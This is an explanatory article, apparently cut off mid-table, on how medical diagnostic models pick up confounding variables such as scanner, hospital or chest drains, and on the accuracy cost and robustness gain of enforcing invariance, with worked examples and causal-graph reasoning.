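# Making clinical prediction models ignore a confounding variable: what it costs in accuracy and what it buys in robustness

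## What it means for a diagnostic model to ignore a variable

A diagnostic prediction model estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease from data such as an X-ray, an electrocardiogram or a health record. Developers train the model, now usually a neural network, on past patients whose diagnoses are known. It learns to use patterns that go with the diagnosis in those patients, including patterns that have nothing to do with illness. If most of the sick patients came from one hospital, and that hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable trace on its images, then the trace predicts the disease. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Several training methods discourage a model from using shortcuts, but they often make it somewhat less accurate.

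In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the infection on chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a network of this kind and trained it as those groups had, on two combined collections. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from a public repository that had gathered them from journal figures and websites. The network could therefore predict the diagnosis from any feature that distinguished the two collections.

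When the team tested the network on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. They had expected the Spanish data to make a cleaner training set, because the positive and negative images came from the same region and were published by the same research team. But networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on Spanish data and badly on the other dataset. Simpler networks showed the same drop, as did a test that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The second result makes it unlikely that the drop occurred simply because the two datasets defined the disease differently.

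DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to find out what the network was using. One possibility was the laterality marker, the small letter that shows which side of the picture is the patient's left or right, because its style differed between the collections. In one published example, pasting the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. Other tests suggested that networks could also detect real changes in the lungs, but the team concluded that these changes accounted for only a minority of the network's performance.

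### The terms

Let Y be the disease label, here COVID-19 or no COVID-19, and X the measurement the model receives, here the X-ray. V is the nuisance variable, which developers want the prediction not to depend on, such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's sex. The source is the population the training data came from, and the target is the population in which doctors use the model. In DeGrave's main experiment, the American and web images represent the source and the Spanish images represent the target. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new patients from the source.

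AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. A pneumonia model with an AUROC of 0.8 gives the patient with pneumonia the higher risk in four out of five such pairs. Random guessing scores 0.5. The networks of DeGrave and colleagues scored above 0.99 on new images from their own training dataset and 0.70 or 0.76 on the other one, depending on which dataset they were trained on, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over random guessing.

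These figures belong to 2020, and to data that people assembled in an emergency. A later COVID-19 model, which *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes, reached 0.82 in its internal test and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. The data differ, so this is no like-for-like comparison, but it does show that a collapse at new hospitals is not inevitable. (The home score is also a good deal less spectacular.)

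A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives 100 patients a 20% risk of pneumonia, about 20 of them have it. AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, so a model can rank them well while its percentages are wrong. A doctor who treats patients above a fixed risk threshold needs accurate percentages as well as a good ranking. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for collapsed lung on MedCLIP, a network pre-trained on medical images and text. The classifier's AUROC was 0.839, but its predictions were overconfident.

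### Why deleting the column is not enough

DeGrave's network had no input field naming the collection each image came from, and it didn't need one. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce errors in predicting Y. Any pattern of pixels that correlates with Y helps, whatever produced it, so the network doesn't have to represent "hospital" as such.

An image can contain a lot of information about V. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify the hospital system that had taken a chest X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the NIH. Metal markers in the corners helped, but painting over them would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each image in a sample of NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough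 to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspected subtle differences in how the images were acquired, processed and compressed. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the imaging system and affect the whole picture, can also act as shortcuts.

Cropping works little better. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues cropped their X-rays to the lungs to remove letters, dates and arrows. They trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using COVID-19 images from a German hospital and images of other pneumonia from the NIH. Its AUROC was 1.00 on new images from those two sources but 0.38, worse than guessing, on images from elsewhere.

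The same holds for health records, where a prostate test or a haemoglobin value still indicates a patient's sex after the sex column is removed. Deleting V from the data therefore leaves information about V in X.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that being able to decode the scanner or hospital from a model's internal representation does not show that the model relies on it. To show that, one has to change V and see whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave's team did with the markers.

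### Two kinds of independence

The strictest definition of ignoring V concerns individual patients. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses X(v) for the measurement the same patient would have produced had V taken the value v. A model f ignores V if f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) for any two values v and v′, which means the prediction would have been the same on the other scanner. Hospitals rarely image a patient on both scanners, so developers can almost never check this. They can check a statistical consequence of it, for which there are two candidates.

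*Marginal independence* means that predictions have the same distribution for every value of V. *Conditional independence* means that predictions have the same distribution for every value of V among patients with the same disease status. In the fairness literature, where V is sex or race, these conditions are called demographic parity and equalized odds. An invented example of 200 patients and a model that either flags a patient or doesn't shows how much the two conditions differ.

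| Patients | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A, pneumonia | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Scanner A, no pneumonia | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Scanner B, pneumonia | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Scanner B, no pneumonia | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Scanner A, all patients | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Scanner B, all patients | 100 | 17 | 17% |

Conditional independence holds because the model flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy on either scanner. Marginal independence fails because it flags 45% of all patients on scanner A and 17% on scanner B. This gap arises entirely because pneumonia is more common among scanner A's patients (50%) than scanner B's (10%). It equals the difference in prevalence (50% minus 10%) times the difference in flagging rates between the sick and the healthy (80% minus 10%), which is 28 percentage points.

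That product is zero only if pneumonia is equally common on both scanners or if the model flags sick and healthy patients at the same rate, which would make the model useless. Even a perfect model would violate marginal independence, since it would flag 50 patients on scanner A and 10 on scanner B. To flag 31 on each, a model would have to miss at least 19 sick patients on A and wrongly flag at least 21 healthy ones on B. The statement that a model ignores the scanner is therefore incomplete unless we specify which kind of independence we mean.

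### Three ways to enforce independence

*Reweighting* changes the training data but not the model. Developers weight each patient so that V and Y are unrelated in the weighted data. The usual weight is the overall frequency of the patient's disease status divided by its frequency at that patient's value of V. In the table, 30% of all patients have pneumonia, so a sick patient on scanner B gets the weight 0.30/0.10 = 3 and a sick patient on scanner A gets 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. After weighting, pneumonia has a frequency of 30% on both scanners, so the scanner alone no longer helps to predict it. Sampling can achieve the same balance. Zech and colleagues built one training cohort with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals and 5% pneumonia at both. Both methods remove the main reason for the model to use V, although it still can. The drawback is that a few patients may have a large influence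 on the model, as when the ten sick patients on scanner B count as thirty.

A *penalty* acts directly on the predictions. During training, the developers minimise the prediction error plus λ times D, where D measures how far the predictions differ between groups and λ sets the weight given to that difference. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy for D, a distance between two distributions that shrinks to zero as they become identical. For marginal independence, they compare all patients with V = 0 to all those with V = 1. For conditional independence, they make this comparison separately among sick and healthy patients, then add the two distances. They compute the penalty on each small batch of training patients, which can make it noisy when disease is rare. A batch of 32 from the table would contain, on average, fewer than two sick patients from scanner B.

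An *adversary* is a second network that developers train to recover V from the main model's predictions or internal representation. At the same time, they train the main model to predict Y well and to make the adversary fail. If the adversary does no better than chance, the developers assume the information about V is gone. To aim for conditional independence, they also give the adversary the true Y, so that the main model's output doesn't help it recover V merely because one scanner is used on more sick patients. An adversary's failure proves only that this network could not recover V, and a stronger one might.

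None of the three approaches works on a dataset like DeGrave's first one, where V and Y coincide completely. Reweighting fails because there are no COVID-19 patients from the NIH to give more weight to. A penalty or an adversary for marginal independence would suppress every sign of the disease along with the signs of the collection, which is why DeGrave and colleagues ruled out a popular family of methods that hide the data source. Conditional independence would impose no constraint, since each disease status has only one collection. The data itself has to change, and in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each institution contribute both positive and negative cases.

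### How to read a causal graph

Whether a model should ignore V depends on how V came to be associated with Y, which researchers draw as a causal graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. In the notation of Veitch and colleagues, a dashed line marks a spurious association, meaning one that exists although neither variable causes the other.

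For the chest X-ray, the graph has three nodes. An arrow runs from Y to X because pneumonia alters the image, and another runs from V to X because the scanner does too. A dashed line joins V and Y. A model receives only X, but it can take a shortcut by inferring V from X and then using the link between V and Y to predict Y.

The dashed line can arise in two ways. Under confounding, V and Y share a common cause. For example, in a district with many old people, age may determine both which hospital patients attend and how likely they are to have pneumonia. Under selection, the way the data were collected creates the link. DeGrave's first dataset is an extreme example because all its COVID-19 cases came from the web and all its negative cases came from the NIH.

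The causal arrow between X and Y can point either way. Inferring a disease from an image it has altered is *anticausal prediction*, because it infers a cause from its effect. Predicting a future stroke from blood pressure and smoking is causal prediction, because both are causes of stroke. The calculation may look the same in both cases, but the direction of the arrow helps determine which of the two independences is appropriate.

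### A question about two populations

Developers train an unrestricted model only to predict well on the source data, so it uses V wherever V helps. They train an invariant model so that its prediction does not depend on V, in one of the senses above. The association between V and Y still holds in new patients from the source, so ignoring V tends to reduce accuracy there. In a target where the association is weaker or reversed, the unrestricted model still uses V as it did in the source, which no longer helps, and the invariant model may do better.

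The choice of target population affects what a test can reveal. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the old ones. If COVID-19 is more common in the same sex at both, a shortcut based on sex will still work at the new hospitals, and testing there won't expose it. The choice between the two models therefore depends on more than a single accuracy figure. It depends on how much accuracy the invariant model loses on source patients, how much it gains on target patients, and which of these populations the hospital's next patients will resemble.

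## Why ignoring a variable can lower accuracy: an example with numbers

A small example, worked by hand, shows both the accuracy lost and the robustness gained. Suppose a source hospital has two scanners, A and B, and 1,000 patients, half of whom have pneumonia. A model can use two features of their X-rays. The true sign, S, is a shadow on the lung. It is present in 80% of sick patients and absent in 80% of healthy ones, so it agrees with the disease label, Y, in 80% of patients. The nuisance variable, V, is the scanner, which the model can recognise from the image. V agrees with Y when a sick patient was scanned on A or a healthy patient on B, which is true of 90% of each group at this hospital.

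We also assume that S and V are independent given Y. Among sick patients, a shadow is equally common on both scanners, and the same is true among healthy patients. Together, these assumptions determine the number of patients in each group.

| Shadow | Scanner | Sick | Healthy | Risk of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| No | A | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Yes | B | 40 | 90 | 31% |
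| No | B | 10 | 360 | 3% |

The best unrestricted model learns the risks in the last column and flags every patient whose risk is above 50%. This includes everyone on scanner A and nobody on scanner B, so its classifications depend only on the scanner. It classifies 900 patients correctly. The best invariant model flags the 500 patients with a shadow and classifies 800 correctly. The two models disagree only on the 260 patients whose clues conflict, of whom the unrestricted model classifies 180 correctly and the invariant model the other 80.

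The risks come from multiplying odds. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 1. A shadow multiplies them by 4 (80% against 20%) and scanner A multiplies them by 9 (90% against 10%), which gives 36 to 1, or 97%. Scanner B divides the odds by 9 instead, so a shadow on scanner B gives 4 to 9, or 31%. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves the general rule in terms of adding log-odds, which is equivalent. The rule requires the two clues to be independent given the disease, so the example assumes they are.

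### The same two models at another hospital

Let r be the share of patients at the target in whom V agrees with Y. The unrestricted model's yes-or-no answer depends only on the scanner, so its accuracy is r. The invariant model's accuracy is 80% whatever r is.

| r | Unrestricted model | Invariant model | Effect of ignoring V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (as at the source) | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
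| 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| 0.1 | 10% | 80% | +70 points |

The models are equally accurate at r = 0.8, which is the invariant model's accuracy. At r = 0.5 the scanner carries no information about the disease, and the unrestricted model does no better than chance, even though the shadow is in the image. At r = 0.1 the association has reversed, perhaps because the new hospital sends its sickest patients to scanner B, and the unrestricted model is wrong about nine patients in ten.

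Only r changes in this table. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on how well an interpretable type of model generalises, calls it correlation shift when spurious associations weaken or reverse in the target, and diversity shift when the target contains inputs unlike any in the training data. A real hospital may differ in both ways. If its images are blurrier, the shadow may be right less than 80% of the time, and the invariant model will then lose accuracy too.

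Experiments with coloured digits gave results close to these numbers. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used images of handwritten 0s and 1s in which the shape matched the label 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in the source data, which were used for training, and 10% of the time in the target data. An unrestricted network scored 90% on new source images and 10% on target images, while a network trained with reweighting and an independence penalty scored 75% on both.

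The strength of the association at the source matters as well. If the scanner agreed with the disease in only 70% of source patients, the shadow would be the stronger clue and the unrestricted model would follow that instead. Its accuracy would then be 80% at every hospital. An experiment with photographs of buses and trucks in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) varied this strength directly. When the researchers raised the share of white trucks in the training data from 75% to 90%, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%. (The two figures use different measures, so they show the direction of the trade and not its exchange rate.)

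### The cost depends on the measure

With V at 70%, ignoring the scanner doesn't lower accuracy, but it does discard information about risk. A patient with a shadow has a 90% risk of pneumonia on scanner A and a 63% risk on scanner B. Both risks exceed 50%, so the unrestricted model flags both patients, as does the invariant model. But the invariant model assigns both patients a risk of 80%. A doctor who treats patients above a 70% risk would treat only the scanner A patient with the unrestricted model, but both patients with the invariant one.

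*Log loss* measures this difference. For each patient, it is the negative base-2 logarithm, in bits, of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. A prediction of 50% always has a loss of 1 bit. For a prediction of 80%, the loss is 0.32 bits if it is right and 2.32 bits if it is wrong. The invariant model is right 80% of the time, so its average loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

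This average has a name in information theory, the conditional entropy H(Y|S), which measures the uncertainty about Y that remains once S is known. As Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, set out, the lowest log loss that any model can reach from a given representation of the data is the conditional entropy of the label given that representation. A model that uses both clues can therefore get down to H(Y|S,V). The cost of ignoring V at the source is the difference between the two:

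I(Y;V|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|S,V)

The left-hand side is the *conditional mutual information* between Y and V given S. It measures how much learning which scanner was used would reduce uncertainty about the disease for someone who had already seen the shadow. It is zero only if the scanner adds no information about the disease beyond what the shadow gives.

We calculate H(Y|S,V) by splitting the patients by whether their two clues agree. When V is 90% accurate, the clues agree in 74% of patients, whose average log loss is 0.18 bits, and conflict in 26%, whose average is 0.89 bits. The overall average is 0.36 bits, so ignoring the scanner raises the loss by 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits per patient. When V is 70% accurate, the clues agree in 62% of patients (0.46 bits) and conflict in 38% (0.95 bits). The overall average is then 0.645 bits, and the increase from ignoring the scanner is about 0.08 bits.

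| Measure at the source | V at 90%: both clues | V at 70%: both clues | Shadow only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.36 bits | 0.645 bits | 0.72 bits |

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) examines which measures of the benefit of extra information meet a basic consistency requirement. The requirement is that processing the quantity to be predicted, without losing anything relevant, must not increase the benefit. If the label has three or more categories, only mutual information qualifies, up to a scaling factor. With two categories, such as sick and healthy, a whole family of measures qualifies, including the gain in accuracy. The requirement therefore doesn't settle which measure to use for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the choice has to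 depend on how doctors will use the prediction.

The break-even point also depends on the measure. With V at 90% at the source, the two models break even at r = 0.8 in accuracy, about 0.74 in log loss and about 0.67 in AUROC. The break-even point is lowest for AUROC because the unrestricted model still ranks patients on the same scanner by their shadows. At r = 0.5, its AUROC is 0.65, although its accuracy is no better than chance. Its log loss there is 1.27 bits, worse than giving every patient a 50% risk, because a few of its very confident predictions are wrong.

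A model can therefore rely on V in a harmful way even if V never changes its yes-or-no answers. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues analysed two-clue examples much like this one in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). In one, the true sign was right 90% of the time, and the spurious clue was right 80% of the time in one training population and 75% in the other. The unrestricted and invariant models gave the same yes-or-no answers throughout. The unrestricted model had a slightly lower squared-error loss in the training populations (0.15 and 0.16, against 0.18). Where the spurious clue was right only 10% of the time, the unrestricted model's loss rose to 0.28, while the invariant model's stayed at 0.18.

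### Three sources of loss

So far the invariant model has lost only *information valid at the source*. Any model that ignores V loses this information if V adds something to the other clues. This is also the loss that makes the model more robust, because the same information causes errors in the unrestricted model where r is low.

The only way to keep the accuracy that V provides is to use V and relearn what it means at each hospital. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows that this is possible without any diagnoses from the target hospital. In the example, the shadow is right in 80% of patients, so the scanner and the shadow agree in a share 0.2 + 0.6r of patients. A hospital that finds agreement in 26% of its patients can infer that r = 0.1, treat scanner A as a sign of health and be right 90% of the time. In the paper's own simulation, where the true sign was right 75% of the time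 and the spurious clue had reversed, an unrestricted model had an accuracy of 9.9%, an invariant one 74.9% and the adapted one 89.2%. The method assumes that the two clues are independent given the disease and that the true sign stays equally reliable. On a medical dataset of tissue images, the paper reports that all the methods performed about equally well once properly tuned, so it shows the large gain only on constructed data.

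A model can also lose *disease signal in mixed features*, the parts of the measurement that both Y and V affect. Suppose scanner B makes shadows fainter. The darkness of a shadow then depends on both the disease and the scanner, so a model whose prediction must be the same on either scanner can't use the uncorrected darkness. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a model excludes mixed features even when they would help in every population.

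The model can avoid this loss if it can separate the two influences. Puli and colleagues give an example with two features, one equal to Y − V plus noise and the other to Y + V plus noise. Each feature depends on both Y and V, but adding them cancels V. In a simulation built this way, an unrestricted model scored 84% at the source and 39% at the target, while a model trained by Puli and colleagues scored 71% at the source and 58% at the target. If no combination of the features removes V and keeps Y, as can happen with brain scans, a strictly invariant model cannot avoid the loss.

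Finally, *an unsuitable training constraint* can remove useful disease signal. The shadow-only model satisfies conditional independence, but it flags 74% of patients on scanner A and 26% on scanner B, because pneumonia is more common on A. If developers require marginal independence instead, the highest possible accuracy from the shadow and the scanner falls to 57%. Developers can avoid this extra loss of 23 points by choosing a different constraint. The choice of constraint becomes important when V is the patient's sex.

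A constraint that is sound in principle can fail in the form developers use. Invariant risk minimisation selects features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training population. Kamath and colleagues showed that its usual simplified version can produce the wrong model, even with unlimited data. In the example where the unrestricted model's loss rose to 0.28, the simplified method's loss rose to 0.38, so it was less robust as well as slightly less accurate at the source.

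Losing source-specific information can improve accuracy once r falls far enough, but losing disease signal lowers accuracy at every hospital. If the invariant model in the example lost another five percentage points because of missing disease signal, and so scored 75% everywhere, the break-even value of r would drop from 0.8 to 0.75. The new hospital would then have to differ more from the old one before ignoring the scanner improved accuracy.

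### What a test on source patients can detect

Developers usually test the finished model on patients set aside at random, to check that it hasn't merely memorised its training cases. The scanner matches the disease as often in these patients as in the training patients, so r is still 0.9. The unrestricted model will score about 90% and the invariant model about 80%, so developers who choose the model with the best test score will pick the unrestricted one. The test correctly measures the accuracy lost by ignoring V, but it can't show the benefit, which exists only where r is below 0.8. A larger test set from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the same ten-point deficit.

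Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, show that this can happen outside constructed examples. They prove for a simple linear model that adding a spurious feature lowers the error at the source and, if its association with the outcome changes enough, raises the error at the target. They then looked for the pattern in Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images from several hospitals. They retrained the final layer of ten pre-trained networks many times, with different random seeds and training lengths, and also used a method that pushes the classifiers to rely on different features. Accuracy at the target first rose with accuracy at the source, then fell as source accuracy continued to rise, so the models that did best at new hospitals were not the ones that did best on the source test.

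Earlier comparisons had mostly found that models with higher source accuracy also did better elsewhere, and one large study had found no trade-off. Teney and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to which models the researchers compared. When they kept only their ordinary models trained for a fixed ten rounds, their own data no longer showed accuracy elsewhere falling as source accuracy rose. They found this inverse pattern, to differing extents, in four of five further datasets, but they say its frequency is difficult to estimate. When shifts are mild, source accuracy may still be a good guide to accuracy elsewhere.

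Developers can detect a model's reliance on V before the model reaches another hospital if they have a record of V and enough source patients who go against the trend to score separately. In the example, predicting from the scanner alone gives the wrong answer for 100 of the 1,000 source patients. The unrestricted model is wrong about all 100, while the invariant model is right about 80 of them. The overall score obscures this difference because the other 900 patients outweigh these 100.

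## How the causal graph predicts the cost

The X-rays in the scanner example had two features, a shadow that depended only on the disease and a trace that depended only on the scanner. In real measurements, the effects of Y and V are less cleanly separated, and V can also have a different causal relation to Y. For instance, age helps to cause many diseases, while a scanner causes none. The accuracy lost by ignoring V differs between these situations, and a team can predict much of the loss from the causal graph before training a model.

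Veitch and colleagues divide the measurement X into three parts. The first, S (the true sign in the example), is unaffected by V. The second carries only the influence of V, like the scanner's trace. The third consists of mixed features. A strictly invariant model, whose prediction for each patient would have been the same on the other scanner, can depend only on S. The statistical relation between S and V therefore determines which independence the model must satisfy. In Theorem 3.2, they derive that relation from the graph in three cases.

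### A spurious association

In the scanner graph, S is linked to V only through the disease, so the two are unrelated among patients with the same disease status. This gives the first part of Theorem 3.2, that an invariant model in anticausal prediction must satisfy conditional independence. Such a model will usually violate marginal independence, as the shadow-only model does.

If the shadow and the scanner's trace are separate features, the model loses only the accuracy that V adds on the source data. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, prove that a loss of this kind is unavoidable for methods that enforce marginal independence. When the test and training populations are the same, a method cannot remove the information about V that an unrestricted model would use without also losing information that helps to predict Y.

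*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) tests this graph on images of handwritten digits. Networks classified digits as smaller or larger than 5, and V was the colour of a strip of noise at the top of the image. An unrestricted network scored 94% at the source and 72% on images where colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained on data that balanced V and Y scored 88% on those images.

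Mixed features make the model lose more accuracy. Jones and Glocker describe ultrasound clinics with different referral policies, so patients at one location are scanned at a later stage of the disease. Here V is the location, and the appearance of the disease depends on it. To satisfy conditional independence, the model must give sick patients at both locations the same distribution of scores, even though the disease is easier to see at one of them. It therefore loses information about the disease that would also have helped at the target.

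In an extreme case, based on an abstract example by Veitch and colleagues, a lesion shows up only on scanner A, so an image contains it only if the patient is sick and was on that scanner. Half the patients are sick, and V agrees with Y in a share r of each group, as before. A model that flags every visible lesion is right for 95% of patients at r = 0.9 and 55% at r = 0.1. A strictly invariant model can't use the lesion, because scanner B would not have shown it. The image contains no other information about the disease, so this model is right for 50% of patients at every r.

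If V affects every feature, a strictly invariant model can use some signal only when V's effects cancel, as when summing two features removed V in Puli's simulation. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that such cancellations almost never occur when the variables are discrete, so the only strictly invariant model is almost always one that gives every patient the same score. Conditional independence is a weaker requirement, and a useful model can sometimes satisfy it even when no useful model is strictly invariant.

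Balancing the data doesn't solve the problem of mixed features either. In another of Schrouff and colleagues' experiments, the colour of the noise depended on both V and Y. A network trained on balanced data scored 90% on its training distribution, but close to 0% on the worst combination of V and Y once colour no longer depended on the digit. Adding a penalty that encourages conditional independence markedly improved the second score.

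### When V causes the disease

Age and body mass index (BMI) help to cause disease, so their association with it is not spurious. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are under 60 and 10% of them have the disease, while 30% of the older half have it. If a shadow multiplies the odds by 4, as before, a younger patient with a shadow has a 31% risk and an older one has a 63% risk. A model that cannot use age predicts 50% for both. It makes the same error at every hospital where age has the same effect, so no gain at the target hospital offsets the loss in accuracy.

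Strict invariance to age also requires more than strict invariance to the scanner. Had an older patient been younger, they might not have developed the disease, and its absence would have changed their X-ray. A strictly invariant model would therefore have to ignore signs of the disease itself. If age and the X-ray have no common cause, the model would also have to satisfy marginal independence, which means giving young and old patients the same distribution of scores even though older patients are more often sick. Conditional independence is a weaker requirement that lets scores rise with age to the extent that the disease becomes more common, but still prevents the model from using age to interpret a shadow on the X-ray.

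*No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on bias in medical imaging data, concludes that unrestricted training is appropriate when the differences between groups are biological, and that developers may sometimes want to encourage the model to use V. The main exception is when V is recorded differently where the model is used. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned from BMI measured in a clinic and then receives BMI that patients report themselves.

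### When V follows from the disease or its treatment

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The arrow here runs from the disease (Y) to the drain (V), because the disease is the reason the patient has a drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain. The AUROC was 0.940 for cases with drains and 0.770 for those without. The overall AUROC was 0.87 because 80% of the cases had drains.

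The accuracy that a model gains from the drain doesn't help patients who still need a diagnosis, because doctors insert a drain only after finding the pneumothorax. Undiagnosed patients don't have a drain for it, and the absence of one can mislead the model. Suppose 80% of sick patients in the training data have a drain and, to invent a figure, 5% of healthy ones do. The absence of a drain then multiplies the odds of disease by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so a patient with a 50% risk based on the lungs alone gets a score of 17%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that untreated cases are the life-threatening ones, while treated cases are usually benign.

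*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in networks trained on CheXpert, another large X-ray collection. The networks distinguished sick patients from healthy patients without drains with an AUROC of 0.85 when the sick patients had drains and 0.77 when they did not. On the NIH images, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.66, so the gap roughly doubled at the new hospital.

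Part of the gap may come from the size of the collapse rather than the drain. If doctors mostly drain larger collapses, cases with drains would be easier to recognise even with the tube hidden. But *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers some evidence that the drain itself matters. In its experiments on CheXpert, AUROC differed significantly between men and women, whose rates of chest drains also differed. When the researchers balanced the data by drain, the difference in AUROC was no longer significant.

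The 2026 results look much better, though they don't show that newer models are free of the problem. Pedersen and colleagues report that their MedCLIP classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 on NIH images with drains and 0.812 on those without. A small gap between these groups is compatible with heavy reliance on drains, because each group contained both sick and healthy patients. Everyone in the first group had a drain according to the labels, so the drain couldn't help to separate the sick from the healthy there. The labels are also doubtful, because software had produced those for the healthy patients and had missed a drain in three of the five images that the team inspected. Pedersen and colleagues still see signs of a shortcut, because the classifier's confidence for patients with and without drains diverged in the late layers of the network, where earlier work had found shortcuts based on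 small, local marks.

An invariant model should satisfy conditional independence here if the other signs of a pneumothorax look the same with and without a drain. If drained collapses are larger, these signs differ, and requiring conditional independence makes the model discard some visible signs of the collapse. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards more information than necessary whenever S and V share a further cause.

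A treatment can also be a legitimate predictor whose meaning varies between clinics. Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years, using a blood or spinal-fluid marker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. A model trained at a clinic that prescribes donepezil only for advanced symptoms would associate a prescription with a high risk of severe dementia, so it would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug early. Butler and colleagues recommend leaving the drug out of the model unless the developers have data from the new clinic and can adjust for its prescribing policy.

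### When the measurement contains causes of the disease

In causal prediction, such as predicting a stroke from blood pressure, the required independence depends on why V and Y are associated.

The first case is confounding. Suppose two clinics have equal numbers of patients, half of them with high blood pressure. Clinic A's patients live in a poorer district, which raises their risk of stroke. The health records also reveal the clinic, for example through the tests it tends to order. The risks in this example are invented and unrealistically high.

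| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure | Share of stroke patients with high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Clinic B | 10% | 30% | 75% |

Blood pressure is unrelated to the clinic among all patients, but the two are related among patients who had a stroke. A stroke patient at clinic B lacks the risk that comes with the poorer district, so high blood pressure is more likely to have contributed to the stroke. An invariant model that uses only blood pressure therefore satisfies marginal independence but violates conditional independence. This is the second part of Theorem 3.2, which holds if there is no selection. A penalty that encourages conditional independence would make the model use blood pressure less.

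Balancing the data creates a link between V and the true causes of Y. Schrouff and colleagues show that a penalty for marginal independence then removes useful information, so they recommend using that penalty without balancing first.

The requirement is reversed when selection creates the association between V and Y. Butler and colleagues describe a specialised hospital that admits patients with severe heart failure or severe asthma. In their example, the two conditions are unrelated in the general population. Patients without asthma are admitted only if their heart failure is severe, so among admitted patients asthma seems to protect against heart failure. Suppose V is asthma and X includes high blood pressure, which can cause heart failure. High blood pressure will then be more common among the admitted patients without asthma, but only because their heart failure is worse. Among patients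 with the same degree of heart failure, blood pressure and asthma remain unrelated. The third part of Theorem 3.2 therefore requires conditional independence, provided that there is no confounding and that the association is purely spurious, meaning that S would be enough to predict Y if V and Y were not associated.

Butler and colleagues would correct for the selection by weighting each patient by one divided by their probability of admission. If the hospital admits a quarter of people like a given patient, that patient would count four times. This requires data on people the hospital did not admit.

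| Causal relation | Example | Independence required | Cost at the source | Effect at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious association, separable features | Scanner | Conditional | What V adds to S | Gain once the association is weak enough |
| Spurious association, mixed features | Stage at which clinics refer patients | Conditional | What V adds, plus disease signal | Smaller gain, or a loss |
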